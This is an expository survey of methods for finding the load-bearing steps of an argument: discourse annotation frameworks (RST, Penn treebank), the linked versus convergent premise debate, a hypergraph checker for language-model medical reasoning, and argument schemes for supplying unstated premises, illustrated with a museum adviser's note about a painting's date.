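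Conditions cause a different problem. In one of Stede's examples, a speaker plans to buy a red sports car if they win next week's lottery. The if-clause is the satellite by definition, but deleting it makes the plan unconditional. Mann and Thompson accepted that their deletion test works badly for Condition and Purpose, where the reader needs both spans to understand the relation.

Stede doubts that nuclearity is a single property. Students had drawn RST trees for 175 German newspaper commentaries, and Stede's group occasionally asked them why they had chosen a particular nucleus. The group added some reasons to the students' answers and listed ten kinds in all. Some concern the writer's purpose, as the theory intends. Others do not, such as that the next sentence continues the same topic, that the span is a main clause, or that the definition of the relation dictates the choice. A statement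 can therefore be marked as a nucleus for reasons unrelated to the argument.

Stede nevertheless finds that nuclearity suits argumentative text better than narrative or explanation, because in an argument the tree tends to reflect how the writer ranks the points. Someone looking for load-bearing steps can therefore use the nuclei as a fair guide to what the writer wants readers to accept, and look for its support in the Evidence satellites.

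### The Penn Discourse Treebank

The other main framework, the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), labels relations between two spans of text, without nuclei or a tree. Its third version contains about 53,600 relations in *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989. An *explicit* relation has a connective, such as "because", "but" or "however". An *implicit* relation has none, so annotators insert the connective that fits best and then label the relation. The labels fall into four classes (Temporal, Contingency, Comparison and Expansion), each divided into finer senses. Contingency includes causes and conditions, while Expansion includes examples, added detail and simple continuation. Annotators can also record that two sentences merely mention the same thing, or that no relation holds.

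Annotators mark only as much text as a reader needs to interpret the relation. This *minimality principle* has a different purpose from a test for load-bearing steps. The word "So" in step 6 signals a result, and an annotator might mark only steps 3 and 4 as its cause, since the pigment is enough to make sense of "So". The specialist's verdict supports step 6 but would then have no link to it.

Implicit relations can change an analysis more. No connective joins step 2, "A specialist judged it a later work", to step 3, about the Prussian blue. If the missing word is "because", the pigment was the specialist's reason. If it is "also", the adviser has two separate pieces of evidence. If the blue turns out to have been added by a restorer, the specialist's judgment still stands under "also", but under "because" it loses its basis, and the only evidence left is the story about the dealer's other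 picture.

### What the labels help an analyst find

Connectives such as "because" and "so" are a quick way to find possible reasons, but they sometimes introduce causes instead. "The varnish is yellow because it is old" explains a fact nobody doubts. RST distinguishes the two: its Evidence relation must increase the reader's belief in a claim, whereas its causal relations connect situations in the world. Penn labels focus more on the situations, so they are less useful for telling an argument from an explanation.

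An analyst should keep a condition with the claim it limits and ask separately whether the condition holds. If the adviser had written "If the blue is original, the picture dates from after 1706", deleting the if-clause would leave a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

Concessions show where the writer sees a weakness. Stede quotes an example from earlier work: "He failed the exam, but he is smart. Let's hire him." The second clause supports hiring, and the first is an objection the writer admits but considers outweighed. Reversing the clauses makes the recommendation sound odd. An analyst tracing support should record a concession as a point against the conclusion, because deleting it makes the case look stronger than it is.

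Restatements are a common source of redundancy. If a report gives the same reason in its introduction and again in its findings, an analyst who is testing deletions can use the restatement label to find both copies and remove them together.

### How well annotators agree

For the second version of the Penn treebank, annotators chose the same sense for 84% of relations, and a later project that labelled TED talks reported 79%. Liu, Aoyama and colleagues (2024) cite both figures in *GDTB*, a Penn-style collection covering sixteen genres, and note that the 84% leaves out some harder material added in the third version, including implicit relations within a sentence. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement.

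Agreement is usually lower when there is no connective. Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023), in *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, cite a project where experts agreed on 58% of implicit relations, with a kappa of 0.47. But training can raise agreement a great deal. On eight documents, Liu and colleagues' own annotators reached a kappa of 0.83 on implicit relations using the middle level of Penn senses, and 0.77 using the finest.

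The choice of framework also matters. *How compatible are our discourse annotation frameworks?* (Demberg, Torabi Asr and Scholman, 2017) compares RST and Penn labels on *Wall Street Journal* articles that carry both. It matched 5,141 relations, about three-quarters of the Penn relations in those articles. Explicit relations corresponded fairly well. For example, 181 of the 215 explicit causal relations in the main comparison had one of four causal labels in RST. But even when "but", "although" or "however" clearly marked some kind of opposition, the frameworks' agreement on whether it was a contrast or a concession was close to chance, with a kappa below 0.1. An analyst looking for weaknesses that a writer admits should therefore check relations labelled as contrasts as well as those labelled as concessions.

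Penn and RST labels matched much less often for implicit relations. Fewer than 40% of the implicit relations that had the Penn label for a reason had one of the expected RST labels, and many had "elaboration", RST's general label for further information. Pyatkin and colleagues cite a later version of the study that puts the overall match on implicit relations at 37%.

The mismatch affects Evidence, the relation that an analyst of arguments most needs. Among 92 implicit relations with the RST label Evidence, Penn annotators had labelled 29 as examples, 28 as restatements (a group that includes added detail) and only 12 as causes. Much of this disagreement is only apparent, because both labels can fit the same sentence. If "Another picture from this dealer proved to be a later copy" followed "This dealer has sold doubtful pictures", it would be both an example of that claim and evidence for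 it. RST annotators label the writer's purpose, while Penn annotators label how the contents of the statements relate. Searching the Penn labels only for causes would therefore miss most of the evidence in this sample.

### How the question shapes the label

Pyatkin and colleagues tested whether the design of a task changes the answers even when the labels stay the same. They took about 1,200 pairs of neighbouring sentences from European Parliament speeches, novels, Wikipedia and the Penn treebank. For each pair, ten crowdworkers inserted a connective and then, if it was ambiguous, picked a more specific one from a list. Another ten wrote a question about one sentence that the other answered, starting from a phrase such as "What is the result of…?" The researchers translated both kinds of response into Penn labels and dropped any label that only one worker chose.

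The two methods shared at least one label for about 88% of the pairs, but their full sets of labels matched for only about 6%. Compared with labels from trained annotators, the connective task produced more false "result" labels than the question task (187 against 110). The question task produced more false "detail" labels, partly because workers could build a question around a single phrase instead of the whole sentence.

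The bias towards results was strongest in the political speeches. Of the relations labelled "conjunction" in the question task, meaning that one statement simply adds to another, 36% were labelled "result" in the connective task, where workers often inserted "considering this". Pyatkin and colleagues think the connective task was more accurate here, because politicians often present a view as following from what they have just said, and the question task had no phrase for that. Argument maps of the same speeches would show different numbers of inferences depending on which set of labels was used.

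### Errors and real ambiguity

Labels can also differ because the text supports more than one reading. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, report that two experts can be expected to disagree on about 44% of implicit relations, yet fewer than 5% of the Penn treebank's entries list a second label. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from error, they examined 100 pairs of text spans that the same three crowdworkers had labelled by inserting connectives. They sorted all 300 labels by whether each matched another worker's label and, if not, why.

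| Finding | Share of the 300 labels |
|---|---|
| Matched at least one other worker's label | 35% |
| The text was ambiguous | 31% |
| A complex sentence misled the worker | 10% |
| Workers differed in noticing or using a subtle cue | 5% |
| The researchers could not justify the label | 11% |
| The design of the task discouraged a suitable label | 8% |

In one ambiguous passage, a man lowers a window during heavy rain and is annoyed that he has no umbrella. One worker focused on the rain and chose concession, because the man opened the window despite it. Another considered the whole passage and chose a label for events that happen at the same time. Both readings are defensible, so a third opinion wouldn't make either one wrong.

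In another pair, the narrator first says that an event left a friend free and the narrator devastated. The next sentence begins "After what happened". One worker labelled the pair as a sequence in time, apparently because of "After", but that word applies only within the second sentence. The two sentences contrast the friends. The temporal label is a mistake, although Yung and colleagues classify it under sentence complexity rather than annotation error.

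The share of error therefore depends on what counts as error. Labels that the researchers could not justify make up about a sixth of all disagreements, and adding the complex sentences raises the share to about a third. Ambiguity accounts for nearly half. The researchers judged the labels without asking the workers to explain them, and Yung and colleagues say that the boundary between ambiguity and error may be blurred in such ambiguous material. Some of the ambiguity also arose because workers saw only a sentence or two on either side of each pair. Someone with the whole document could often rule out one of the readings.

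Some workers chose "no relation" when they found a pair hard to interpret. One of the three did so for a passage that says the planet has no room for two factions that both want to rule it, and then that one of them must give way. Most readers would see an inference there. A "no relation" label may therefore reflect a worker's uncertainty, so it is weak grounds for treating a step as noise.

### When a discourse parse is useful

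Discourse parsers, which label relations automatically, have the same difficulty with missing connectives. Liu and colleagues trained one on the Penn treebank, and on other Penn articles it labelled 88% of explicit relations and 60% of implicit ones correctly. On their own collection of sixteen genres, the figures fell to 68% and 40%. Accuracy on implicit relations ranged from 72% for news to 11% for conversation, and courtroom transcripts had the lowest accuracy overall. The test set had only 1,531 relations, so the figures for single genres are rough. Yung and colleagues give 64% as the best recent accuracy for implicit relations on the Penn data.

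A parse is most useful where a connective marks the relation and the connective's possible meanings are very different. Demberg and colleagues found that the two frameworks almost always agreed on whether "while" referred to time or to a contrast. The label is then good evidence that the writer presents one statement as a reason, condition or objection, but it doesn't show whether the reason is good. If the adviser had written "The picture is handsome, so it was not painted in the 1650s", a parser could correctly label the second clause as a result, even though the first clause doesn't support it.

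When no connective joins two steps, a parse is better used as a list of pairs to check. An analyst can try both "because" and "also" between the steps and look in the rest of the document for anything that rules one out. If both still fit, the analyst should keep both readings and check whether the conclusion depends on the same steps in each. The analyst also has to look for links beyond neighbouring sentences, since Penn annotators looked for most implicit relations only between adjacent sentences in a paragraph. A laboratory result on page two of a medical report may be the main support for a recommendation on page nine, and a Penn-style parse would show no link between them.

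## Telling joint support from independent support

In the museum adviser's note, the Prussian blue in step 3 and its position beneath the oldest varnish in step 4 jointly support the claim about the picture's date. If a conservator finds that the blue lies on top of the varnish, a restorer probably added it, and the pigment no longer dates the picture. The specialist's verdict in step 2 and the dealer's record in step 5 still stand.

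Premises give *linked* support when they support a conclusion only, or mainly, in combination. They give *convergent* support when each supports it separately. Steps 3 and 4 give step 6 linked support, and steps 2 and 5 each support it separately, so step 6 has three lines of support. An argument map with one arrow per step hides this because it shows four similar arrows to step 6.

The grouping affects which steps are load-bearing. Refuting one linked premise breaks its whole line of support, but refuting a convergent premise leaves the other lines in place. To remove all support for step 6, a critic would have to refute steps 2 and 5 and either step 3 or step 4. Step 8 is more vulnerable because its main support comes from steps 6 and 7, which are linked. Refuting either would leave only the dealer's record as a reason not to buy.

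### Walton's five tests

The grouping in this example is easy to see but hard to define. *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (Yu and Zenker, 2022) reviews five tests that the philosopher Douglas Walton collected in 1996. The tests apply to arguments with two premises.

| Test | What the analyst supposes | The premises are linked if |
|---|---|---|
| Falsity / no support | One premise is false | The conclusion has no support left |
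| Falsity / insufficient support | One premise is false | The conclusion has too little support left |
| Suspension / no support | Nobody knows whether one premise is true | The conclusion has no support left |
| Suspension / insufficient support | Nobody knows whether one premise is true | The conclusion has too little support left |
| Degree of support | Nothing; the analyst compares the premises together with each one alone | They are much stronger together |

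Steps 3 and 4 are linked on both falsity tests. If step 4 is false, a restorer probably added the blue, and if step 3 is false, the blue's position is not evidence about the date.

The result of the suspension/no support test depends on which step the analyst suspends. With step 4 suspended, nobody knows where the blue lies, but the presence of Prussian blue is still some reason to suspect a later date, so the pair looks convergent. The pair looks linked if the analyst suspends step 3 instead, because the position of an unidentified blue is no reason to suspect a later date. Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, points out that the tests allow this kind of contradiction because they don't specify which premise to suspend. The other two tests make the pair linked, provided that Prussian blue of unknown position is weak evidence, which depends on how often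 restorers used it on old pictures.

A much-discussed example is harder to classify: a man's swimming trunks are wet and his hair is plastered down, so he has been swimming. On one reading, these are two separate signs, and on another, each premise closes a gap in the other. A shower could flatten his hair, but few people shower in trunks. The trunks could be wet from the wash, but washing them wouldn't flatten his hair. The suspension/no support test favours the first reading, since either sign alone is some reason to think he swam. The insufficient-support version could favour either reading, depending on how sure one needs to be.

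The degree-of-support test doesn't reliably separate joint from independent support. In an early version by Stephen Thomas, who coined the term "linked" in a 1970s textbook, premises were linked if removing one weakened the support at all. That makes the swimmer's two signs linked, which Yu and Zenker call counterintuitive, and would make nearly any pair of useful premises linked too. A later version requires the premises to be "much" stronger together but sets no threshold for "much".

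Removing a premise is a better test of whether it is load-bearing than assuming it is false. *The TRUE Test of Linkage* (Vorobej, 1994) gives an argument with twenty-six premises, from "Queen Anne is rich" to "Queen Zenobia is rich", and the conclusion that all queens are rich. If one premise is removed, the argument still has twenty-five examples. But if one of these queens is poor, her premise and the conclusion are both false. A falsity test could therefore class the premises as linked even though the argument hardly needs any one of them.

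Walton recommended using the tests only alongside other evidence, such as the type of argument, its context, and phrases like "here is another reason". Goddu (2007), in *Walton on Argument Structure*, objects that Walton only sketches what an analyst should do when these kinds of evidence conflict. Walton appeals to the speaker's commitments, but Goddu replies that these may conflict too.

### Judging strength before structure

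Analysts usually map an argument before they evaluate it. Yu and Zenker object that Walton's tests reverse this order, because an analyst can't tell whether support is insufficient, or absent, without first judging how strong it is.

They argue that this leads to inconsistent judgments. Suppose someone argues that the man has been swimming because his trunks are wet and wet trunks mean a person has been swimming. Most analysts would call these premises linked, which on an insufficient-support test means that wet trunks alone aren't enough to support the conclusion. But if wet trunks and flattened hair are convergent premises for the same conclusion, the test implies that wet trunks alone are enough.

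Yu and Zenker argue that supplying the second argument's unstated rule about wet trunks before testing doesn't solve the problem. The analyst would then have to supply a rule for the wet trunks in the first argument too, and the rule already stated there would no longer be needed. An analyst can avoid most of this trouble by comparing lines of support instead of sentences. Wet trunks and the rule about them form one line in both arguments, whether or not the text states the rule.

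Yu adds a counterexample in which someone prefers an air conditioner to a fan on the grounds that it costs less and is easier to install. Readers see two separate reasons. But both are false, and a false premise supports nothing, so suspending either one leaves the conclusion with no support. The premises are therefore linked under the suspension/no support test.

A defender of the test can have analysts assume the premises are true. A lower price would then be some reason to prefer the air conditioner, however hard it was to install. Yu and Zenker reply that this gives the argument's structure only on the assumption that no premise is false. That limitation seems minor when the aim is to find load-bearing steps, because an analyst choosing which steps to check wants to know what the conclusion would rest on if all the steps were true. But the analyst still has to judge how much support true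 premises would give, so the main objection stands.

Vorobej had already answered a version of it in 1994, arguing that evaluation has several stages, so a rough early judgment of strength can help an analyst decide what to examine next. Vorobej's test uses only three levels of support: conclusive, some and none. An argument is linked if removing at least one premise lowers the level. The test is meant to find arguments with a weak link, so of all the tests it comes closest to identifying load-bearing steps.

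If steps 3 and 4 are the only premises, the argument is linked, because removing step 3 leaves the conclusion with no support, even though removing step 4 leaves some. An argument for buying a car because it is the cheapest, safest and most comfortable and has the best warranty is convergent under Vorobej's test, because removing any one reason leaves three others.

Three levels are too few for most informal arguments, though. Suppose the adviser had only steps 3, 4 and 5. Removing step 3 would leave the dealer's record as the only reason to doubt the date. The case would almost collapse, but the level of support would still be "some", so the test would find no weak link. Vorobej allows for finer levels, but an analyst who adds them must again decide how large a loss matters.

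### Counting patterns of argument

Yu proposes using *argument schemes*, which are common patterns of defeasible reasoning such as argument from expert opinion, to group premises without judging their strength. An argument is linked if it can fit only one scheme, and only once. It is convergent if it can fit several schemes, or one scheme several times.

The swimmer's trunks and hair each fit the scheme for argument from sign, so they are convergent. The wet trunks and the rule about wet trunks together fit that scheme once, so they are linked. The air-conditioner argument is not a problem, because false premises can fit a scheme as well as true ones. The number of sentences doesn't matter either. "Warren Buffett is an expert on investing and says Coca-Cola is a good company" is one argument from expert opinion, even if someone splits it into four premises.

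For the adviser's note, the method gives the expected three lines of support: a specialist's opinion, a sign of the picture's age and an inference from the dealer's record. It also separates reasons that need different checks. The museum would ask about training and conflicts of interest to check the specialist's opinion, but it would need a laboratory to check the pigment.

Yu acknowledges that the method needs a reasonably complete list of schemes and that some schemes overlap. One well-known list has sixty-five schemes, and Yu sees no compelling evidence that any argument falls outside it. Yu also argues that disagreement over which scheme an argument fits won't change the number of instances. This seems optimistic, because step 4 could be part of the argument from the pigment or a separate argument for the unstated claim that the blue is original. An analyst who chose the second reading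 would count two instances and might wrongly conclude that steps 3 and 4 are independent reasons.

Even a correct count of the lines of support doesn't show which ones the conclusion depends on. Three convergent reasons might each be enough alone, or they might be so weak that all three are needed. Yu deliberately leaves that question to evaluation.

### Whether the distinction is needed

In *Against Making The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, Goddu (2006) doubts that anyone will find a sound definition of the distinction and argues that critics don't need one. Grouping premises as linked or convergent is supposed to show which ones a critic must refute, but the premises a critic must refute can change while the argument stays the same. In Goddu's example, someone argues that a die is a cube because it is red and shows an odd number. How much each premise matters depends on which dice it could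 be.

Goddu's own counts need correcting because only the cubes can show an odd number, so the premise that the roll is odd is conclusive by itself. The three bags below illustrate the intended point. They contain ordinary red cubes, red four-sided dice with only even numbers, and blue four-sided dice with only odd numbers. Someone draws a die at random and rolls it.

| Red cubes | Red four-sided dice | Blue four-sided dice | Chance of a cube with neither premise | Chance of a cube if it is red | Chance of a cube if it is odd | Chance of a cube if both |
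|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 11% | 20% | 11% | 100% |
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 77% | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| 16 | 1 | 72 | 18% | 94% | 10% | 100% |

Suppose an 80% chance is enough to accept the conclusion. With the first bag, the argument fails if it loses either premise. With the second, it fails only if it loses both. With the third, it fails if it loses "red" but not if it loses only "odd". If the conclusion had to be certain, the argument would fail with any of the bags if it lost either premise. Neither the wording nor the logical form of the argument determines which premises are load-bearing.

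A definition based on form has similar problems. The philosopher James Freeman treats premises as linked when a rule of inference uses them together. *Freeman's Syntactic Criterion for Linkage* grants that this captures the intuitive cases. But the criterion misses some arguments that fail when one premise fails, and some arguments that meet it are easy to repair after losing a premise.

Goddu also describes how to evaluate an argument without grouping its premises. The evaluator asks whether the premises are sufficient, checks each one, removes any that fail, and asks whether the rest are still sufficient. This works well for someone who intends to check every premise. But someone who wants to know in advance which premises deserve checking would have to try removing them in combination. Four premises have 15 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. A rough grouping makes the work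 manageable by suggesting which removals to try first.

Groups of premises can also overlap. Suppose the adviser had argued that the pigment dates from after 1700, that the canvas does too, and that a picture with either is not from the 1650s. The last premise works with each of the others, so it belongs to two linked pairs. Goddu uses an argument of this form to show that premises can't always be divided into separate groups.

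Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, keeps the distinction but argues that it applies primarily to types of support, not types of argument. Support is convergent when the premises divide into groups that each count for or against the conclusion independently. Whether to divide the premises of a particular text is a matter of judgment. Dividing them is more reasonable when the text uses a word like "besides" or gives a diagnosis that lists several symptoms. When the reasons for and against dividing them are about equally strong, there may be no fact of the matter. On this view, the swimmer example doesn't need a solution. An analyst can assess the two signs separately and then ask how well they support the conclusion together.

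Hitchcock also warns against assuming that a linked argument fails whenever one of its premises does. In one example, the premises are that life on Mars would make the planet's atmosphere unstable, that the atmosphere isn't unstable, and that Mars is an asteroid. The conclusion is that there is no life on Mars. The third premise is false, but the conclusion follows without it.

Doubting a premise can also affect an argument differently from deleting it. Readers who never see step 4 tend to assume that the blue is original, but they can't assume this if the adviser includes the step and a conservator calls it doubtful. An analyst who tests steps only by deleting them could therefore miss that step 4 is load-bearing.

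### An inference hypergraph

Computer scientists have built a similar distinction into programs that check the reasoning of language models. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) represents a chain of thought as a *hypergraph*, a map in which one link can start from several steps at once. A link from steps 3 and 4 together to step 6 shows linked support, and separate links from steps 2 and 5 show convergent support.

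The program takes each step in turn and considers sets of one or two earlier steps that might support it. The question or case description counts as the first step. A language model then gives each set one of four labels:

- *Entailment*: the set establishes the step.
- *Implied*: the set gives the step weak but meaningful support.
- *Neutral*: the set doesn't give the step enough support.
- *Contradiction*: the set conflicts with the step.

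Next, the program drops neutral links and keeps contradictions only as evidence against a step. It also drops an "implied" link if the nearest premise is three or more steps back, because a weak connection over a long distance often reflects only a shared topic. Finally, it keeps a pair of premises if they support the step more strongly together than either does alone. If one premise does just as well alone, the program keeps only the link from that premise. This resembles Walton's degree-of-support test, so Yu and Zenker's objection applies here too, because the program has to assess the strength of the support to determine its structure.

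The program then searches backwards from each step. A step is grounded if *any* of its premise sets is grounded (the "OR" part), but a set is grounded only if *every* step in it is (the "AND" part). The search succeeds when all the branches it needs reach the case description. The program labels a step *supported* if it has a grounded set, *orphan* if it has no usable links, and *unsupported* if all its links fail further back.

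Suppose a model wrote the adviser's note from a file containing the specialist's letter, the pigment analysis and the dealer's record, but nothing about the varnish. Four possible premise sets for step 6 might give the following results.

| Premise set | Label | Steps back to the nearest premise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | Entailment | 2 | Kept, but fails because nothing grounds step 4 |
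| 2 | Implied | 4 | Pruned as too distant |
| 3 | Implied | 3 | Pruned as too distant |
| 5 | Implied | 1 | Kept, and succeeds because the file contains the dealer's record |

The program tries steps 3 and 4 first because entailment is the stronger label. The file confirms step 3, but step 4 is an orphan, so the AND condition fails. The program then tries step 5 and finds it in the file, so it counts step 6 as supported, based on the weakest of the adviser's three reasons. The pruning rule discarded the specialist's opinion only because it came four steps earlier. This would be a serious fault in a long report that gives its evidence first and its conclusions later.

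A step can also be grounded without being load-bearing. If the file describes the picture as a Dutch still life and calls it handsome, step 1 is supported, but the advice doesn't need it. The program checks what supports each step, whereas an analyst looking for load-bearing steps needs to know what each step supports. The analyst could use the same hypergraph to find out, by removing a step, searching backwards from the conclusion again, and seeing whether any complete route remained. In this example, removing step 5 would leave step 6 unsupported, but if the file also confirmed step 4, steps 3 and 4 would still ground step 6.

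### Testing the hypergraph on medical reasoning

Kohli and colleagues tested their program on a new dataset, UroReason. It contains 40 real cases in paediatric urology, each with a small language model's recommendation and reasoning, for a total of 305 steps. Two physicians, one senior and one junior, labelled each step correct, incorrect or uncertain, based on whether it was clinically appropriate, supported by the case and safe to trust. They marked 160 steps correct, and Kohli and colleagues counted the other 145 as problems.

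One patient came for a follow-up visit after testicular pain, and an ultrasound had confirmed a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum). The model concluded that no further imaging was needed. The physicians marked this wrong because the patient needed an annual ultrasound to track testis size. The program found three pairs of earlier steps that might support the conclusion, but every pair contained an ungrounded step, so it labelled the conclusion unsupported.

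In the same case, the program and the physicians disagreed about other steps. The model had reasoned that an emergency was unlikely because the patient had no fever, no blood in the urine and no sudden severe pain. The physicians accepted this step, but the program labelled it an orphan. The program also labelled a remark about a "benign vascular or mechanical cause" as supported, but the physicians found it too vague. The physicians' labels record clinical soundness, so they don't show whether a step is grounded in the rest of the text, let alone whether the recommendation depends on it.

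Kohli and colleagues compared the program with language models that judged each step directly. Their main score, balanced F1, combines the share of sound steps that a method accepts (A) with the share of problem steps that it flags (F):

balanced F1 = 2 × A × F / (A + F)

Accepting or flagging steps by coin toss would score about 0.5. The last column below gives the published rates as numbers of steps.

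| Method | Sound steps accepted | Problem steps flagged | Balanced F1 | Steps judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergraph with labels from GPT-OSS-120B | 52.5% | 64.1% | 0.577 | 177 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, judging directly | 81.9% | 43.4% | 0.568 | 194 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging directly | 90.0% | 40.7% | 0.560 | 203 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, judging directly | 95.0% | 20.7% | 0.340 | 182 |
| Qwen3-30B, judging directly | 95.6% | 4.1% | 0.079 | 159 |

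Every direct judge missed more than half of the 145 problem steps, and Qwen3-30B flagged only 6. This is good evidence that a model can miss problems in fluent medical reasoning when it simply reads the reasoning and gives a verdict.

The evidence that the hypergraph does better is weaker. Its lead over GPT-5.4-mini is only 0.009. It caught 93 problem steps to GPT-5.4-mini's 63 but flagged 76 sound steps to GPT-5.4-mini's 29, so it judged fewer steps correctly overall. GPT-OSS-120B judged slightly more steps correctly by itself than as part of the hypergraph method, so much of its gain in balanced F1 comes from flagging more steps. The extra false flags may be acceptable when missing a bad step is dangerous and a physician can review every flag. The direct judges were also small or mid-sized models, and stronger ones might do better. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the best direct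 judge beat the best hypergraph, 0.724 to 0.676.

The mix of failures also differed between medicine and mathematics. Depending on which model supplied the labels, 38% to 46% of the medical steps were orphans and 6% to 10% were unsupported. In mathematics, 26% to 32% were orphans and 23% to 33% were unsupported. Kohli and colleagues conclude that medical reasoning tends to introduce plausible claims without connecting them to the case, while mathematical reasoning more often builds on a step that has already failed.

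Some medical orphans may instead depend on knowledge that the text leaves out. A physician knows that fever and sudden severe pain can be signs of a urological emergency, so their absence is reassuring. But the instructions for labelling links require the model to treat the stated premises as the only ones available, so a sound inference that depends on an unstated medical fact can appear unsupported.

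## Finding unstated premises with argument schemes

A physician can supply the medical fact that makes the absence of fever reassuring, but someone outside medicine may not notice that the inference depends on such a fact. Argument schemes, which Yu used to decide which premises belong together, can also reveal missing premises. A scheme is a template with slots for the premises and the conclusion, so an analyst can fit an argument to it and see which slots are empty. Each scheme also has a list of *critical questions*, each about one way an argument of that kind can fail.

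The most influential collection is in a 2008 book by Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, which describes 60 main schemes.

### Argument from expert opinion

This scheme has two premises:

- *Premise:* E is an expert in field F.
- *Premise:* E asserts A, which is a claim in field F.
- *Conclusion:* A is probably true.

Step 2 of the museum adviser's note ("A specialist judged it a later work") fits the template. E is the specialist, and A is the claim that the picture is later than the 1650s. The adviser states the second premise but only hints at the first, never mentioning what the person specialises in. The argument therefore rests on the unstated premise that the specialist is an expert in dating Dutch still lifes.

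The critical questions expose more. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, illustrate them with the argument that nobody needs sunscreen in May because a Dr. Smith says so. Adapted to step 2, their questions give this list:

| Critical question | Unstated premise | If the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| Is the source an expert in this field? | The specialist can date Dutch still lifes | Step 2 gives almost no support |
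| Is the source trustworthy and unbiased? | The specialist has no stake in the sale | Step 2 gives little support |
| What were the source's exact words? | "Later" means later than the 1650s | Step 2 may give no support |
| Do other experts agree? | Other specialists would not date the picture to the 1650s | The support is weaker |
| Does the claim fit the other evidence? | Nothing else points to the 1650s | Other evidence may outweigh the specialist |

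The question about exact words is easy to overlook. If the specialist called the picture "a later work", meaning one from late in the artist's career, the picture could date from 1658, and step 2 would give step 6 no support.

An unanswered question doesn't automatically defeat the argument. The adviser should be able to name the specialist's field, but a critic who suggests bias normally needs some reason for the suspicion, since otherwise nobody could rely on an expert.

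### The premises behind the pigment

Steps 3 and 4 fit a different scheme, argument from sign. Lindahl, Borin and Rouces Gonzalez (2019), in *Towards Assessing Argumentation Annotation*, give its two premises: A is true in this situation, and B is generally true when its sign, A, is true. The conclusion is that B is true. Here A is the presence of Prussian blue beneath the oldest varnish, and B is that the picture dates from after about 1706. The note states the first premise but not the second, which combines two claims:

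- Paint cannot be older than its pigment.
- The blue beneath the oldest varnish belongs to the original picture.

Both are load-bearing, because the pigment would not date the picture if either were false. But the first is practically certain, so nobody needs to check it. The second would be false if a restorer added the blue. An analyst can find this possibility through one of the scheme's critical questions, which is whether anything else could account for the sign.

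In the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, a *warrant* is the general rule that connects the evidence to the claim, such as "Paint cannot be older than its pigment." *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), a proposed format for recording machine reasoning, includes the warrant among the parts of an argument that make hidden premises visible. An analyst using Toulmin's model knows to look for a rule, while one using a scheme also has an idea of what the rule is likely to be and how it might fail. An analyst who looked only for a general rule could miss the claim that the blue is original, because that claim is about one picture.

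A supplied premise that merely restates the inference gives a reader nothing new to check. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) require the stated and supplied premises together to entail the conclusion. To avoid mere restatement, they also require the argument to fit a recognisable scheme. One of their examples is a tweet arguing that nobody had proved the COVID-19 vaccine would stop infection, because Deborah Birx, a former White House coronavirus coordinator, said so. This fits the scheme "argument from position to know", and the missing premise is that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines. A reader can check that premise separately from what Birx said.

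Supplying premises also risks attributing to the writer a claim they did not make. The adviser needs the blue to be original, but does not need the stronger claim that no restorer ever touched the picture. Attributing that stronger claim would make the argument look easier to refute than it is, so an analyst should supply the weakest premise that completes the argument.

Finding unstated premises is worthwhile because readers often accept implied claims that they would dispute if they were stated. Pastor and Oostdijk describe a study of Italian campaign slogans in which voters mostly did not challenge the implied claim that the Left would introduce property taxes or open the borders. When pilot versions stated the same claims openly, people objected at once.

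### A procedure

An analyst can apply schemes in five stages:

1. Choose the scheme with a decision key, a series of either-or questions like those that biologists use to identify species.
2. Fill the scheme's slots from the text.
3. List the slots that remain empty.
4. Ask the critical questions and note which ones the text answers.
5. Mark the answers that would defeat the conclusion.

In *A Decision Tree for Annotating Argumentation Scheme Corpora*, Lawrence, Visser and colleagues (2020) apply their decision tree to an argument from the first 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Clinton argued that nobody on the terrorist watch list should be able to buy a gun, because a person who is too dangerous to fly is too dangerous to buy a gun. The argument is classified as practical reasoning from analogy because it doesn't depend on a source's opinion or character, its conclusion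 is about a course of action, and it supports that conclusion by comparing the action directly with another one, not by citing the action's outcome.

The comparison with flying is explicit, but the premise that everyone on the watch list is too dangerous to fly is unstated. This premise is load-bearing for the word "anyone", because if officials put some people on the list by mistake, the argument supports only a narrower ban. The analyst would also ask whether the two cases differ in a way that matters, for example because the US Constitution protects gun ownership.

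At the last stage, an analyst should record separately whether a bad answer would defeat one line of support and whether it would defeat the conclusion. For example, if the adviser's specialist turns out to be an expert on silver, only step 2 fails.

### How often people choose the same scheme

Visser, Lawrence and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating Argument Schemes*, tested the decision key on all 505 arguments that earlier annotators had found in the Clinton–Trump debate. Two trained annotators matched 97% of them to one of Walton's 60 schemes, using 38 different schemes. Argument from example was the most common, with 81 cases. Argument from expert opinion, which is common in textbooks, occurred only three times.

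They also classified the same arguments with the Periodic Table of Arguments, a system by the argumentation theorist Jean Wagemans. It builds 36 types from three choices:

- whether the premise is a plain statement or a comment on the conclusion as a whole, such as "Einstein said so"
- whether the premise and conclusion share a subject or a predicate
- whether each of them states a fact, a value or a policy.

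| | Walton's schemes | Periodic Table of Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Types available | 60 | 36 |
| Arguments classified | 97% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.723 | 0.689 |
| Share of arguments that both annotators classified | 10.2% | 10.4% |

The Periodic Table left more arguments unclassified because an argument gets no type if annotators can't make even one of the three choices. They couldn't choose between subject and predicate in 73 cases. Its types are also less direct guides to missing premises. They describe Clinton's argument as a value judgment supporting a policy about the same subject, which shows what kind of statement needs checking but doesn't point to the comparison with flying.

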